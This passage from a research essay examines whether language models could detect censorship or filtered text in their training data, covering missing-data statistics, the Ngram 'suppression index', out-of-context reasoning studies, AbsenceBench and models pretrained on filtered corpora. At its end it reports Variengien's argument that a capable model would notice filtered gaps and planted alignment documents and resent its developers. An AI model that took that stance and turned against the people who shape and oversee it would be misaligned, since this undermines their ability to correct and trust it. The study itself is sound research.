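Asking a model directly about its own honesty worked much less well. The smaller Qwen3 model admitted to inaccuracies after 52% of its truthful answers but only 21% of its untruthful ones, so an admission was evidence that the answer was truthful. The model judged the same answers fairly well when they were presented as another model's.

A model can also be wrong about why it lacks information. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) note in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* that models whose developers made them forget something after training most often attribute the gap to their training data or its scope. That explanation is false, because the information was in the training data and the developers suppressed it later.

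If Model B answered that its training data contained little about Orlec, it would appear to have detected a gap, the second level of recognition, when no gap existed. Model A, whose developers filtered its corpus, could give the same answer and be correct. To tell the two apart, users would have to test the model's knowledge of Orlec rather than ask it why it is silent.

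## When silence in a corpus is evidence of removal

A model's report that it has little training text about Orlec can be accurate without giving any reason to suspect censorship. Any such reason has to come from the text that remains. Statisticians, philosophers and historians have long drawn conclusions from incomplete records, and their methods also apply to studying a corpus. Experiments are needed to determine whether language models reason this way.

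### Two histories that produce the same corpus

A simple model of censorship has two unknowns. For each kind of text x,

observed(x) = original(x) × survival(x)

Here original(x) is the number of documents that would exist if nobody had interfered, and survival(x) is the chance that such a document reaches the corpus. Because original(x) includes articles that people were too afraid to write, self-censorship lowers survival(x).

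Two very different countries could have produced the same corpus of 500 newspaper articles about dams, with 450 describing repairs and 50 describing failures.

| | Articles about repairs | Articles about failures |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1, without interference | 450 | 50 |
| Country 1, chance of survival | 1 | 1 |
| Country 2, without interference | 450 | 450 |
| Country 2, chance of survival | 1 | 1/9 |
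| The corpus from either country | 450 | 50 |

In Country 1, dams seldom fail and the press reports everything. In Country 2, failures are as newsworthy as repairs, but censors remove eight in nine articles about failures. If the articles that survive in Country 2 happen to match Country 1's word for word, a program that reads only the corpus must give the same result for both countries. Two language models trained on these corpora in exactly the same way would be identical, so neither could identify which country its training data came from.

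Dividing the observed count by any survival rate above zero gives an original count that fits the corpus perfectly. The 50 articles about failures could be all that is left of 500 or 5,000, and the corpus only sets a minimum of 50. If the survival rate is zero, the corpus doesn't even set a useful minimum. Model A's corpus would contain no report of deaths at Orlec whether three hundred people had drowned or none. Scripted articles add a third unknown, because the observed text then includes both what survived and whatever the government inserted.

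Real censorship usually leaves text that looks odd in some way, but judging it odd requires an assumption about what the original looked like.

### Missing not at random

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when a researcher can safely ignore the process that made data go missing. Statisticians now sort missing data into three categories based on Rubin's work, which the textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* describes. An archive of old newspapers could lose articles in any of these ways:

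- **Missing completely at random.** Damp destroys one article in ten, whatever it is about. The rest of the archive still has the right proportion of articles about dam failures.
- **Missing at random.** Despite the name, the losses here follow a pattern, but one that researchers can see. Suppose a fire destroyed half of the articles from northern newspapers and none from southern ones, and a catalog lists how many each newspaper printed. Researchers can correct for the fire by counting each surviving northern article twice.
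- **Missing not at random.** Whether an article is missing depends on what it said. A censor removed the articles about dam failures because they were about dam failures.

Rubin showed that a researcher can ignore the process that made data missing if the data are missing at random and the process is "distinct" from the quantity under study, which roughly means that knowing about one gives no information about the other. He called these the weakest general conditions for ignoring the process. Censorship by subject violates them. To estimate how often dams failed from the surviving articles, a researcher must also estimate what the censor did, and the previous example shows that the articles alone are not enough to determine that.

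A corpus is also harder to work with than most incomplete data, because a missing article leaves no blank. When people skip a question in a survey, the researcher can count the blanks.

Text can be missing not at random even without a censor. Koplenig (2016), in *Analyzing lexical change in diachronic corpora*, quotes the linguist William Labov's remark that historical documents "survive by chance, not by design", and adds that wealthy people's writings probably survived more often. If wealthy people wrote more favorably about landlords, the surviving documents would be biased in favor of landlords, much as if a censor had selected them.

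Every method of telling whether text was removed or never written depends on information from outside the corpus. This can be data, such as a foreign newspaper, a library catalog or a leaked directive. It can also be an assumption, for instance that disasters of the same size usually get about the same amount of coverage.

### "I would have heard about it by now"

People often rely on an assumption about coverage without noticing. A column in *Illinois Times* gives the example of fans who worry that their team will trade its star player. They can reasonably take the lack of news as a sign that he is staying. *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011), a chapter by the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, takes its title from this reasoning.

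*The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) adopts, with small changes, Goldberg's five conditions for trusting an inference from silence. The table applies them to a newspaper reader who concludes that no dam has failed because the press has not reported a failure.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Source existence | Some newspaper covers dams |
| Reliable coverage | The newspaper would discover a failure and report it |
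| Sufficient interval | The newspaper has had enough time to do so |
| Silence | The reader has seen no such report |
| Receptivity | The reader would have seen the report if a newspaper had printed one |

When all five conditions hold, silence is good evidence. Pedersen and Kallestrup argue that for subjects with such coverage, the lack of adequate evidence for a claim is adequate evidence against it. They reject, at least for these subjects, the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence.

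An inference from silence fails when people overestimate how much their sources cover. A columnist in Illinois Times told a friend that extreme world poverty had fallen greatly in two decades. The friend denied it because he thought he would have heard about it. But news outlets had given the subject little coverage.

Censorship can mislead a language model in the same way. A censor breaks the condition of reliable coverage, and a developer who filters out a newspaper's website breaks receptivity, because the report existed but never reached the model. A model that assumed good coverage would infer from the silence that the Orlec dam had held. Pedersen and Kallestrup also discuss Axel Gelfert's point that news often passes through a chain of sources and has to get through each one. For a language model the chain is unusually long, running from witnesses through newspapers, websites and web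 crawlers to the developer's filters.

Detecting censorship starts from the same assumption but reaches a different conclusion. A reader who believes that the press would have reported a dam failure, and finds no report, can conclude that either no dam failed or something stopped the report. Goldberg's reader trusts the press and concludes that no dam failed. But a reader who finds a memoir that mentions "the summer the dam broke" has a reason to believe that one did, and so should start to doubt the press.

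Both readers need to know that the press normally covered dams. If local newspapers never wrote about dams, their silence about Orlec isn't evidence for either conclusion, so a good level 3 answer about Orlec would point out that the local press had covered repairs at other dams in detail.

### How much one gap proves

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how strong this kind of evidence can be. Suppose a corpus contains a passing mention of an event but no article about it. For events like this one, assume that:

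- someone removed the coverage of 2% of them;
- if nobody removed the coverage, there is a 5% chance that the corpus has no article anyway;
- if someone did remove it, there is a 90% chance that the corpus has no article, since a censor may miss a copy.

The rule multiplies the odds of removal before seeing the gap by the ratio of the two chances:

odds of removal = (0.02 / 0.98) × (0.90 / 0.05) = 18/49

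Odds of 18 to 49 are a probability of 18/67, or about 27%. The gap is 18 times as likely with removal as without it, but removal is still the less likely explanation because it was rare to begin with.

| | Coverage removed | Coverage not removed | Probability of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All events | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| Events with one gap | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| Events with two independent gaps | 162 | 24.5 | 87% |

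The last row adds a second gap of the same kind, such as a yearbook of national accidents that also has no entry for the event. This raises the probability of removal to about 87%, but only if the two gaps are independent, meaning that without removal, one would not make the other more likely. Such gaps often aren't independent, because an event too minor for a newspaper article may also be too minor for a yearbook. If half of the ordinary events that lack an article also lack a yearbook entry, the second gap raises the probability only to about 40%.

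The calculation also assumes that censors leave the passing mentions in place. Suppose they also delete the mentions of nine in ten censored events. Of the 200 censored events, only 20 would still have a mention, and about 18 of those would have no article. With the 490 ordinary gaps unchanged, removal would account for only about 18 of 508 gaps, or 3.5%. More thorough censorship therefore hides most events completely and also makes the remaining gaps weaker evidence of removal.

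If the censor deletes every mention of the event, the corpus contains no evidence of the removal. It also lacks any mention of countless events that never happened, so a reader would have no reason to ask about Orlec.

### Believing a source that selects

A reader who suspects censorship should also adjust how much they believe the reports that remain. How strongly a printed statement counts as evidence depends on what its source would have printed if the statement were false.

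Suppose a reservoir is suddenly empty, and a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the dam failed and a 90% chance that it is under repair. The newspaper then reports repairs. Assume that any newspaper would always report real repairs, but that after a failure, a free newspaper would falsely report repairs 1% of the time and a controlled one 80% of the time. The report lowers the probability of a failure to 0.1% if the newspaper is free, but only to about 8% if it is controlled. If a single order produced a hundred reprints of the report, the probability would still be about 8%.

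In *On Bounded Distrust*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that someone who knows a source's unwritten rules and incentives can learn a lot from it without trusting it. A censored newspaper, for example, has little reason to falsify football results. If it reported that a dam had failed, the report would be very strong evidence, because the newspaper has a strong incentive to hide such news. But this method requires knowing which source made each claim, and a language model often lacks that information.

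### Four kinds of trace

A trace is a feature of the remaining text that is more likely if someone removed or replaced part of the original. The table lists four traces, each with the assumption it depends on and an innocent explanation.

| Trace | Assumption about uncensored text | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A reference to something absent | People write about the things they refer to | Nobody wrote the article, or the crawler missed it |
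| A frequency that drops and recovers | Interest in a subject changes gradually | Writers used another name, or the mix of texts changed |
| Uniform phrasing | Independent writers choose different words | Newspapers bought the same report from a news agency |
| Disagreement between languages | Major events get coverage in many languages | Readers in different countries have different interests |

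References to missing text are most useful when the corpus makes clear what should be there. If an archive has issues 211 and 213 of a newspaper, issue 212 almost certainly existed. A reply that quotes a deleted post is nearly as good as evidence that the post existed. An ordinary mention of an event is much weaker evidence of a missing article, since most events people mention never get one. None of these shows who removed the text. If a developer excludes a whole internet forum from a corpus, people on other sites will still refer to it, just as they would if a government had closed it.

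Uniform phrasing, which helped identify scripted articles in Chinese newspapers, is evidence of added text rather than removed text. It is more suspicious when every account of an event has the same wording, because independent reporters would normally have worded at least a few differently. Developers often erase this evidence by accident when they remove duplicates from a corpus.

A change in frequency can be misleading if writers simply changed their vocabulary. The phrase "the Great War" became much less common in English books after 1941 because people had begun to call the war "World War I", not because anyone had suppressed it. *Guideline for improving the reliability of Google Ngram studies*, a guide to using word counts from Google's scanned books, therefore recommends checking synonyms and comparing several languages.

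### Names in German books under the Nazis

The Great War example comes from *Quantitative Analysis of Culture Using Millions of Digitized Books* (2011), which also contains the best-known attempt to detect censorship from word counts. Michel, Shen and colleagues counted how often each word or short phrase appeared each year in about 5.2 million books that Google had scanned, roughly 4% of all books ever published.

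The suppression of the Jewish artist Marc Chagall left a clear trace in German books. His name rapidly became more common in both English and German books from the late 1910s. It then declined in German, where his full name appeared only once from 1936 to 1944, compared with nearly 100 times from 1946 to 1954. The Harvard Gazette (2010) reports that his prominence in English books grew about fivefold while he was almost absent from German ones. Michel and colleagues found similar patterns for Leon Trotsky in Russian, Tiananmen Square in Chinese, and the Hollywood Ten, a group of filmmakers whom American studios blacklisted in 1947.

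They then looked at lists of people whose work the Nazis had banned. The typical fall in how often German books used these people's names varied greatly from list to list.

| Group | Names | Change in median use |
|---|---|---|
| Writers on philosophy | 35 | −76% |
| Writers on politics | 117 | −60% |
| Artists | 100 | −56% |
| Writers of literature | 147 | −27% |
| Writers on history | 53 | −9% |
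| Nazi party members | 547 | +500% |

The rise in Nazi names is weak evidence of propaganda. These people had come to power, and authors in any country write more about those who govern them.

#### The suppression index

To find victims without a list, Michel and colleagues calculated a "suppression index", s, which compares how often a name appeared during the Nazi period with how often it should have appeared. The supplement by Michel and colleagues gives the exact method. They took a name's average frequency in German books from 1925 to 1933 and treated it as the value for 1929. They treated its average from 1955 to 1965 as the value for 1960. A straight line between those two points gave the expected frequency in 1939, the middle of the Nazi period. Because 1939 is 10 years into a 31-year interval, the formula works out as:

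s = F(1933–45) / [(21/31) × F(1925–33) + (10/31) × F(1955–65)]

F is the name's average frequency in each period. Suppose a name made up 31 of every billion words before the Nazi period and 62 of every billion afterwards. Its expected frequency is 21 + 20 = 41 per billion. If it appeared 4.1 times per billion, s is 0.1. An s of 1 means no unusual change.

The researchers started with 56,500 people, the 500 most famous born in each year from 1800 to 1913 according to their analysis of Wikipedia biographies. They dropped anyone whose name appeared fewer than five times per billion words in German text before 1933, because the counts for rare names vary too much by chance.

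In English, the values clustered around 1, and fewer than 1% of people had an index below 0.2 or above 5. In German, 9.8% were below 0.2 and 1.5% were above 5. Chance would spread the German values more widely, because the German corpus is only about a tenth the size of the English one, but it can't easily explain why so many more names fell sharply than rose. The low scorers included Pablo Picasso (0.12), the architect Walter Gropius (0.16) and Hermann Maas, a Protestant minister who helped Jews flee (below 0.01).

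#### Checking the index against an expert

Michel and colleagues also tested whether a human expert would agree with the scores. They listed the 50 people with the lowest scores and the 50 with the highest together in alphabetical order. Without seeing the scores, a guide at Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, who had advanced degrees in German and Jewish literature, classified each person as someone the Nazis had suppressed, someone who would have benefited from the regime, or neither.

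| Expert's judgment | 50 lowest scores | 50 highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | 29 | 7 |
| Benefited | 2 | 25 |
| Not obviously affected | 19 | 18 |

The researchers report 81% agreement with the expert because 29 of the 36 people she considered suppressed had low scores. For people who benefited, agreement was 93%. Both percentages exclude the 37 people she put in neither group. Of the 50 people with the lowest scores, she judged only 29 (58%) to be victims of suppression. Some of the other 21 may have been victims she didn't know about, but these 50 were the most extreme cases in the data, and agreement would probably be lower for the rest of the 9.8%.

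The index also misses many people whom the Nazis did suppress. A 76% fall, the median for banned philosophers, would give an index of roughly 0.24, which is too high to meet the cutoff for strong suppression. And because the list of people came from modern Wikipedia, it excludes anyone whom the Nazis erased so successfully that nobody later wrote a biography.

A bigger limitation for language models is that the formula needs text from before and after the censorship. Someone studying German books in 1940 would have seen Chagall's name disappear, but could not have known that it would return, and artists' names also disappear when they go out of fashion. The index would not work for Orlec at all, because the censorship began on the day of the disaster and hardly anyone had written about the town before then.

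Comparing similar people can replace some of the missing information. The screenwriter Albert Maltz and the director Elia Kazan were about equally famous until a congressional committee called them to testify about communism. Maltz refused, the studios blacklisted him, and his name became less common in books. Kazan eventually named others, and his name kept becoming more common. Because the two had been similarly famous, a general loss of interest in Hollywood figures is a poor explanation for Maltz's decline, though a single pair could still differ by chance.

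### A censor or a library?

The index is reliable only if the collection of German books stayed roughly the same apart from Nazi censorship. Koplenig (2015), in *The Impact of Lacking Metadata*, disputes that it did. Google released the word counts without a list of the books behind them, to avoid breaking copyright law. Koplenig reconstructed some of the missing information from the counts and found evidence that books published in Switzerland were heavily overrepresented in the German corpus for the years of the Second World War. He concludes that it is unclear whether the results of Michel and colleagues reflect censorship at all.

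In the selection model, Nazi censorship was one of several filters a book had to pass to enter the corpus. A university library also had to buy and keep it, Google had to scan it, and software had to convert the scan to text. Michel and colleagues excluded 49% of the German volumes for poor text recognition, compared with 11% of the English ones. Many German publishers of the time still used the Fraktur typeface, which is hard for such software to recognize, so this step may have removed a larger share of books from some publishers and years than from others.

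*Characterizing the Google Books Corpus* (Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds, 2015) describes a similar problem in English. Capitalized "Figure" became more common than "figure" in the 1960s, as would be expected if scientific books, with their numbered figures, made up a growing share of the collection. A change in how people wrote would not easily explain it.

Koplenig's criticism is serious, but it affects some results more than others. Swiss publishers did not have to obey Nazi censors, so a corpus with too many Swiss books might make suppression in Germany look milder than it was. The expert's judgments also agree with the index far more often than they contradict it, which a random change in the mix of books would not produce. The 9.8% figure is the weakest result because a change in subject matter could have lowered the frequency of many names that nobody had banned. A list of the books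 would let researchers check this by analyzing German and Swiss publishers separately.

### The objection from ordinary scarcity

Most subjects get little coverage for ordinary reasons, and a gap left by a censor can look exactly like one that was always there. Citizen Lab faced this difficulty with Baidu Baike's short article on Ai Weiwei. A single gap is therefore often weak evidence of removal. The earlier figure of 27% depended on the assumption that 5% of comparable events would lack an article without any removal. If that share were 50%, as it might be for accidents in small towns, the same gap would raise the probability of removal from 2% to only 3.5%.

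The objection is less convincing when there are many events to compare. Ordinary scarcity should depend on things like the size of a town, the number of deaths and the distance from a newspaper office, whereas a censor chooses reports by their content. Suppose a researcher finds 100 natural floods and 100 dam failures that survivors blamed on the government, with similar death tolls in similar towns. If 5 of the floods and 40 of the dam failures have no article, obscurity is a poor explanation, because it should have affected both groups about equally. The researcher could be fairly confident that something had selected the reports by content, even without knowing whether any particular dam failure had been censored.

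The researcher would still need to find out what did the selecting. A developer's filter that dropped pages with violent vocabulary might also remove more articles about dam failures, if those articles described the deaths in more detail. The researcher could test for this by checking whether equally graphic articles about floods are missing too. Journalists might also have written less about dam failures because they found them uninteresting, though that seems unlikely when so many people had died.

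Estimating the ordinary rate of gaps is a harder problem, because an estimate from the same corpus already includes the censor's work. If censors have removed half of all articles about accidents, at least half of the accidents may have no article, and a program that learned what was normal from this corpus would treat a missing article as unremarkable. Heavy censorship is therefore harder to detect from the corpus alone than occasional censorship. Michel and colleagues found that suppression in Nazi Germany was the rule rather than the exception, and comparing German books with English ones showed them how unusual the German pattern was.

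## Whether models can work out what was removed

A researcher who compares reported dam failures with reported floods can infer that reports of failures were removed. A language model's pretraining data contains the same evidence, but it is scattered over millions of documents, and nobody asks the model to make the comparison. Researchers have tested some of the abilities a model would need, such as inferring a fact that no document states and spotting an omission. They have also trained several models on text with a known gap.

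### A city without a name

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) starts from a problem with filtering dangerous knowledge out of a corpus. Even if developers delete every statement of a fact, other documents may still contain hints that a model might combine. Drawing a conclusion from facts spread across the training data, with none of them in the prompt, is called out-of-context reasoning. Model A would need it to infer the deaths at Orlec from a fall in the town's population and a new cemetery.

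In one task the researchers replaced the names of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos with random ones such as "City 50337". They trained GPT-3.5 further on statements giving the distance or direction from each hidden city to known cities, with 5,045 examples per hidden city. Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometers away, so no single statement was enough to identify the hidden city. They also added small errors to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorized.

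The test questions included none of these distances, and the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. When asked which city a name stood for, it answered correctly 56% of the time. It could also use what it had inferred about the city to answer a further question. When choosing between the city's local food and dishes from neighboring countries, it gave the right dish an average probability of 57%.

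The models apparently worked out the cities during training rather than when they answered. An ordinary GPT-3.5 essentially failed when the researchers instead put up to 200 of the examples in its prompt.

### Coins and functions

A second task used biased coins. The models were trained on the results of individual flips and then had to state how likely each coin was to land heads. Telling a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the models had to combine many examples. Their direct answers were often wrong. But models trained on the 80% coin gave the answer "0.8" a higher probability than models trained on the 70% coin. This difference was enough to classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models correctly, so asking a model only once might not reveal what it learned from the flips.

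In a third task, GPT-3.5 learned to predict the outputs of 19 arithmetic functions with random names. It could then write definitions for most of the simple ones, such as x + 14, and work backward from an output to an input. It struggled with functions that both multiply and add. It was also poor at combining functions, and beat the baseline by only 6% when it had to apply one function to the result of another.

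The names seem to have helped. In a harder version, the researchers mixed the outputs of two functions and named neither. The models identified the pair more often than chance, but still did poorly. This suggests that models may struggle to recognize censorship, because censors often target names. If they delete the word "Orlec" everywhere, the fall in population and the new cemetery no longer share a label.

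The hidden city is also a much easier case than Orlec. GPT-3.5's earlier training data had covered where Paris is, so the model only had to match the distances to it, whereas Model A's training data never mentioned the dam failure under any name. A censor might leave five clues among millions of unrelated documents, while GPT-3.5 was given 5,045 similar statements in a row. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to manage the more complex reasoning that would matter for safety. That conclusion may be out of date, because GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both, and current models are far more capable than either.

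### Chess without checks

A newer experiment removed a whole kind of event from the training data. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained small models on chess games in which no check occurs. A check is an attack on the king that the player must respond to immediately. They then showed the models the first check in games the models had not seen.

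The models trained without checks ranked the human player's move first among the legal replies in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on ordinary games. A stricter test used pairs of positions and two moves, one legal only in the first position and the other legal only in the second. The largest model trained without checks preferred the legal move in both positions in 78% of pairs, compared with 93% to 97% for models trained on ordinary games.

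Related positions probably supplied much of this knowledge. Even when not in check, a player may not make a move that exposes the king to attack, and ordinary games contain many positions where this rule matters. When Marosi and Antal left such positions out of the training in a related experiment, the model learned 63% less about checks from the remaining games. Leaving out other kinds of positions reduced this learning by 33% or 19%. Similarly, a model could learn something about censored dam failures from uncensored reports of bridge collapses.

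A model may also fill a gap with whatever is normal elsewhere. In another version, the researchers left the checks in the games but did not train the model to predict the replies. This model put 48% of its probability on moves that would have been legal if the king had not been in check, compared with 2% for a normally trained model. Model A similarly treats the empty reservoir at Orlec as having been under repair, like the other reservoirs in its training data.

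Models can't infer some kinds of missing information. Marosi and Antal also trained a model on a notation for molecules in which a digit marks the place where a ring of atoms closes. Without training on these digits, the model gave the correct digit a probability of only 0.0004 and wrote another atom instead. The digit is a convention, and nothing else in the notation implied it. By the same logic, a model might infer that people died at Orlec, but it could hardly infer their names.

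### From a clue to an explanation

Attributing a gap to censorship takes a different kind of reasoning, abduction, in which the model chooses the best explanation for something it observes. It would need to connect the gap with a fact it learned elsewhere, such as "this government hid disasters from the press".

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested a simple case in *Out-of-Context Abduction*. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on questions and answers describing three invented chatbots: Pangolin, which always replies in German; Albatross, which gives only wrong yes-or-no answers; and Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. The training text described these habits but included no examples of them. The researchers then showed each model a conversation in which its own earlier replies followed one of the habits, and asked the model for its name and how it behaved.

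GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time after seeing one or more German replies, and 49% of the time without seeing any replies. The German text therefore explains only part of the result. The models did not reliably identify Albatross or Axolotl, and GPT-4o mini failed with all three.

In a second experiment, researchers trained the models in stages on replies with more and more words that begin with vowels. The GPT-4o model that had read the descriptions learned the habit faster and needed four stages to reach a level that an ordinary GPT-4o reached after seven. It also began to call itself Axolotl, though less often in the later stages.

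Imran and colleagues therefore have only weak evidence that a model can sometimes explain an observation with a fact from its training data. The observation was also easy to see, since the German replies were in the prompt. To recognize censorship, a model would have to explain the absence of text it has never seen.

### A missing fact and a missing report

If Model A did infer that the Orlec dam had failed, it would reach level 4 without recognizing that anyone had removed the reports. The hidden-city experiment illustrates this difference. Someone had concealed the name of Paris, and the model worked it out, but the researchers never asked why the text used a number instead. A model can answer "Paris" without any view about whether someone hid the name.

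To conclude from the missing fact that something was removed, the model would have to expect a report of the failure, establish that its corpus contained none, and judge censorship more likely than other explanations. Historians have to do all of this too, but the second step is much harder for a language model because it normally can't search its training text the way a historian can search an archive. It has only what it retained from training. It may fail to recall a report because censors removed it, or because it appeared once among billions of sentences and left no usable memory.

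The model could reduce this doubt by comparing subjects. If it can recall detailed local reports about repairs at a dozen similar dams but only the official statement about Orlec, poor memory becomes a less likely explanation for the gap. This comparison would be easiest if the model wrote down what it could recall about each dam, because it could then look for the missing entry in its written list.

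### Finding omissions in a prompt

Models have found it surprisingly difficult to identify what is missing from a document even when they are given the original. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about 10% of the lines or numbers removed, and asked them to list what was missing. The documents were poems, number sequences, and proposed code changes. The two versions together averaged about 5,000 tokens, which is short for these models.

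The scores below combine how many missing items a model found with how many of the items it listed were really missing. A perfect score is 100.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with written reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with written reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
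| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.7 | 29.5 | 23.1 | 30.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

Models found added text far more easily than deleted text. When the researchers inserted lines about Harry Potter instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code changes. Part of the difference may be that lines about Harry Potter stand out in a nineteenth-century poem. But even Mixtral, which scored 14.7 on omissions, scored perfectly on a standard test of finding an inserted sentence in a text of the same length.

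Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism a language model uses to compare each token with the other tokens in the text and give more weight to the relevant ones. A deleted line leaves no tokens for attention to weight. To test this, the researchers put the words "missing line" in the copy wherever they had removed something. The score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without written reasoning rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and the average relative gain for three models was 41.9%. A row of underscores helped less.

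This result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also shows the model where to look and how many items to list, which would make the task easier for any reader. A censor does not leave markers. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of models that check medical notes, likewise notes that nobody can insert a marker without already knowing where the gap is.

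The medical study found a more practical remedy by using a program to search for better instructions. The resulting instructions made the model list what a note should contain and then check for each item, so it looked for specific things instead of trying to notice what was missing. A model could apply this method to Orlec by listing what a local newspaper would have printed in August 1987 and checking whether it knew of any such articles. The list would still depend on the model's assumptions about normal coverage, which it may have learned from a censored press.

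#### Newer models

In June 2026 AbsenceBench's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash first, so the published scores are too old to be a guide to current models. Fu and colleagues point out that a model that can run code could solve the task with a short program that compares the two versions.

A more recent paper, *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), tested GPT-5.1 without giving it an original to compare against. The model reviewed lists of acceptable answers in which the researchers had planted errors. It reliably detected wrong answers that had been added. Where the full set of right answers was known, however, it proposed additions to complete lists about as often as it found real omissions, so finding omissions did not show that it could tell a complete list from an incomplete one. GPT-5.1 is no longer a leading model, but any test for censorship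 would also need to measure how often a model reports omissions when nothing is missing.

All of these tests concern omissions in a prompt, not in a training corpus. AbsenceBench even includes the complete original in the prompt, which nobody has for a censored corpus. The attention-based explanation may not apply to training data either, because pretraining changes the model's weights rather than giving it a text to look back at. A low score is therefore only weak evidence that a model could not detect a gap in its corpus, and a perfect score would not be evidence that it could.

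### Models with known gaps

The most direct way to test recognition is to train a model on a corpus with a known gap and ask it what is missing. Several groups have already built suitable models for other purposes. Two of them wanted to keep dangerous knowledge out of their models. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed text related to biological threats, and *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) removed discussion of AI to find out whether stories about badly behaved AI make models behave badly. Marosi and Antal's study of chess also included a model that had read very little about Rust, a programming language. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford,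 2026) described a model trained only on English text from before 1931.

| Study | What the developers removed | What the model still knew |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Documents with two or more terms from a list on dangerous biology (8.42% of pretraining documents) | About as much as chance when it could not compare answer choices, more in multiple-choice tests |
| Chen and colleagues | Documents that a classifier judged harmful | 30.8% correct on weapons-related questions, down from 33.7%, where guessing gives 25% |
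| Tice and colleagues | Discussion of AI, including fictional machines (a filter flagged 9.30% of pretraining data) | Basic facts about AI |
| Marosi and Antal | 97% of the text about Rust | 52% accuracy in predicting Rust terms, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model |
| Levine and colleagues | Everything written after 1930 | Some facts about Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War and the United Nations |

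The main experiments in these studies measured what the models knew, what they could do, or how they behaved. None involved asking a model whether part of its training text was missing, so there is no result to report on the most obvious question, even though suitable models exist.

#### How complete the gaps are

Most of these gaps are partial. Anthropic's filter reduced accuracy on weapons questions by only 2.9 percentage points. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because they measure it relative to how far the unfiltered model scored above chance. By that measure, the filtered model kept two-thirds of the knowledge. Such a model might fail to detect a gap simply because the gap is small.

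The training data for the *Deep Ignorance* models had less of the targeted material left in it, because O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. The models still lacked most of the missing knowledge after further training on about 300 million tokens of the removed material, but they could answer questions about it when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. So Model A would probably use a survivor's memoir correctly if given one, even though its training data contained nothing similar.

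Filtering did not shrink the training sets. Tice and colleagues replaced the removed documents with repeated copies of other documents, and Chen and colleagues drew replacements from a larger pool. If a government removed reports about dams and newspapers filled the space with weather and sport, the total amount of text would not reveal the censorship either.

#### What talkie was asked

Talkie's training data was limited by date, not by subject. Levine and colleagues collected 260 billion tokens from old books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions, and used a classifier to reject documents that mentioned anything from after the cutoff date. Some later facts got in anyway. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks...* gives examples: a book from 1925 may have a preface from 1960, or a library catalog may list the wrong year. Modern software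 for reading scanned pages can also insert modern facts by mistake.

The developers measured talkie's surprisal, or how improbable the model rated the text, on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Surprisal rose for events after 1930, peaked in the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. They also tested whether talkie could learn to write computer programs from examples, and it wrote a few very short ones correctly. When people asked it to describe 2026, it predicted a Europe of railways, with steamships linking London and New York in ten days.

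The Decoder also reports that the model, in response to a question about a second world war, predicted that one was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", though its answer included a warning about tensions in Europe and between China and Japan. But Levine and colleagues found that the same model had learned some details of that war. The leaked facts apparently did not affect its answer, at least on that occasion. This resembles the case of a model that has learned that a government lies but still repeats the government's account.

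These leaks would make talkie an interesting model to question. Its training data contains a great deal about the 1920s, a little about a war in the 1940s, and almost nothing else from that decade. A careful reader of that data might ask why the rest was missing. Even if talkie gave a good answer, it would not be recognizing censorship, because nobody selected the text based on its content about the war. The developers chose the 1930 cutoff because American copyright on the works had expired.

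#### A test that these models would allow

The filtered models for biology and AI have matching models trained on unfiltered text, which a good test of level 2 needs. Researchers could ask both models in a pair which subjects their training text covers less than it should, and check whether only the filtered model singles out the filtered subject.

O'Brien and colleagues have published their models but did not train them to hold conversations, so a researcher would have to add that training or phrase the question as a text to complete. The models from Tice and colleagues are easier to question because they have been through post-training. All of them have fewer than 7 billion parameters and are much less capable than the leading models, so a larger model might succeed even if these failed.

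### Would a capable model notice and object?

Some people expect more capable models to notice such gaps without being asked, and to resent them. Variengien (2026) made this argument in *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, posted on the forum LessWrong in June. The post responded to work by Tice and colleagues, who had also added about 5.5 billion tokens of artificial documents about well-behaved AI to one model's training text. This reduced the share of test questions on which a model chose a harmful action from 45% to 9%, a larger improvement than from filtering alone.

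Variengien's argument has several steps:

- The artificial documents are recognizable, because nothing else in the corpus refers to them.
- A capable model that examines itself will notice them, and will also notice the holes where its developers removed text.
- It will look for a description of itself that fits these facts, and its corpus offers one in the many stories about children whose parents raised them on lies.
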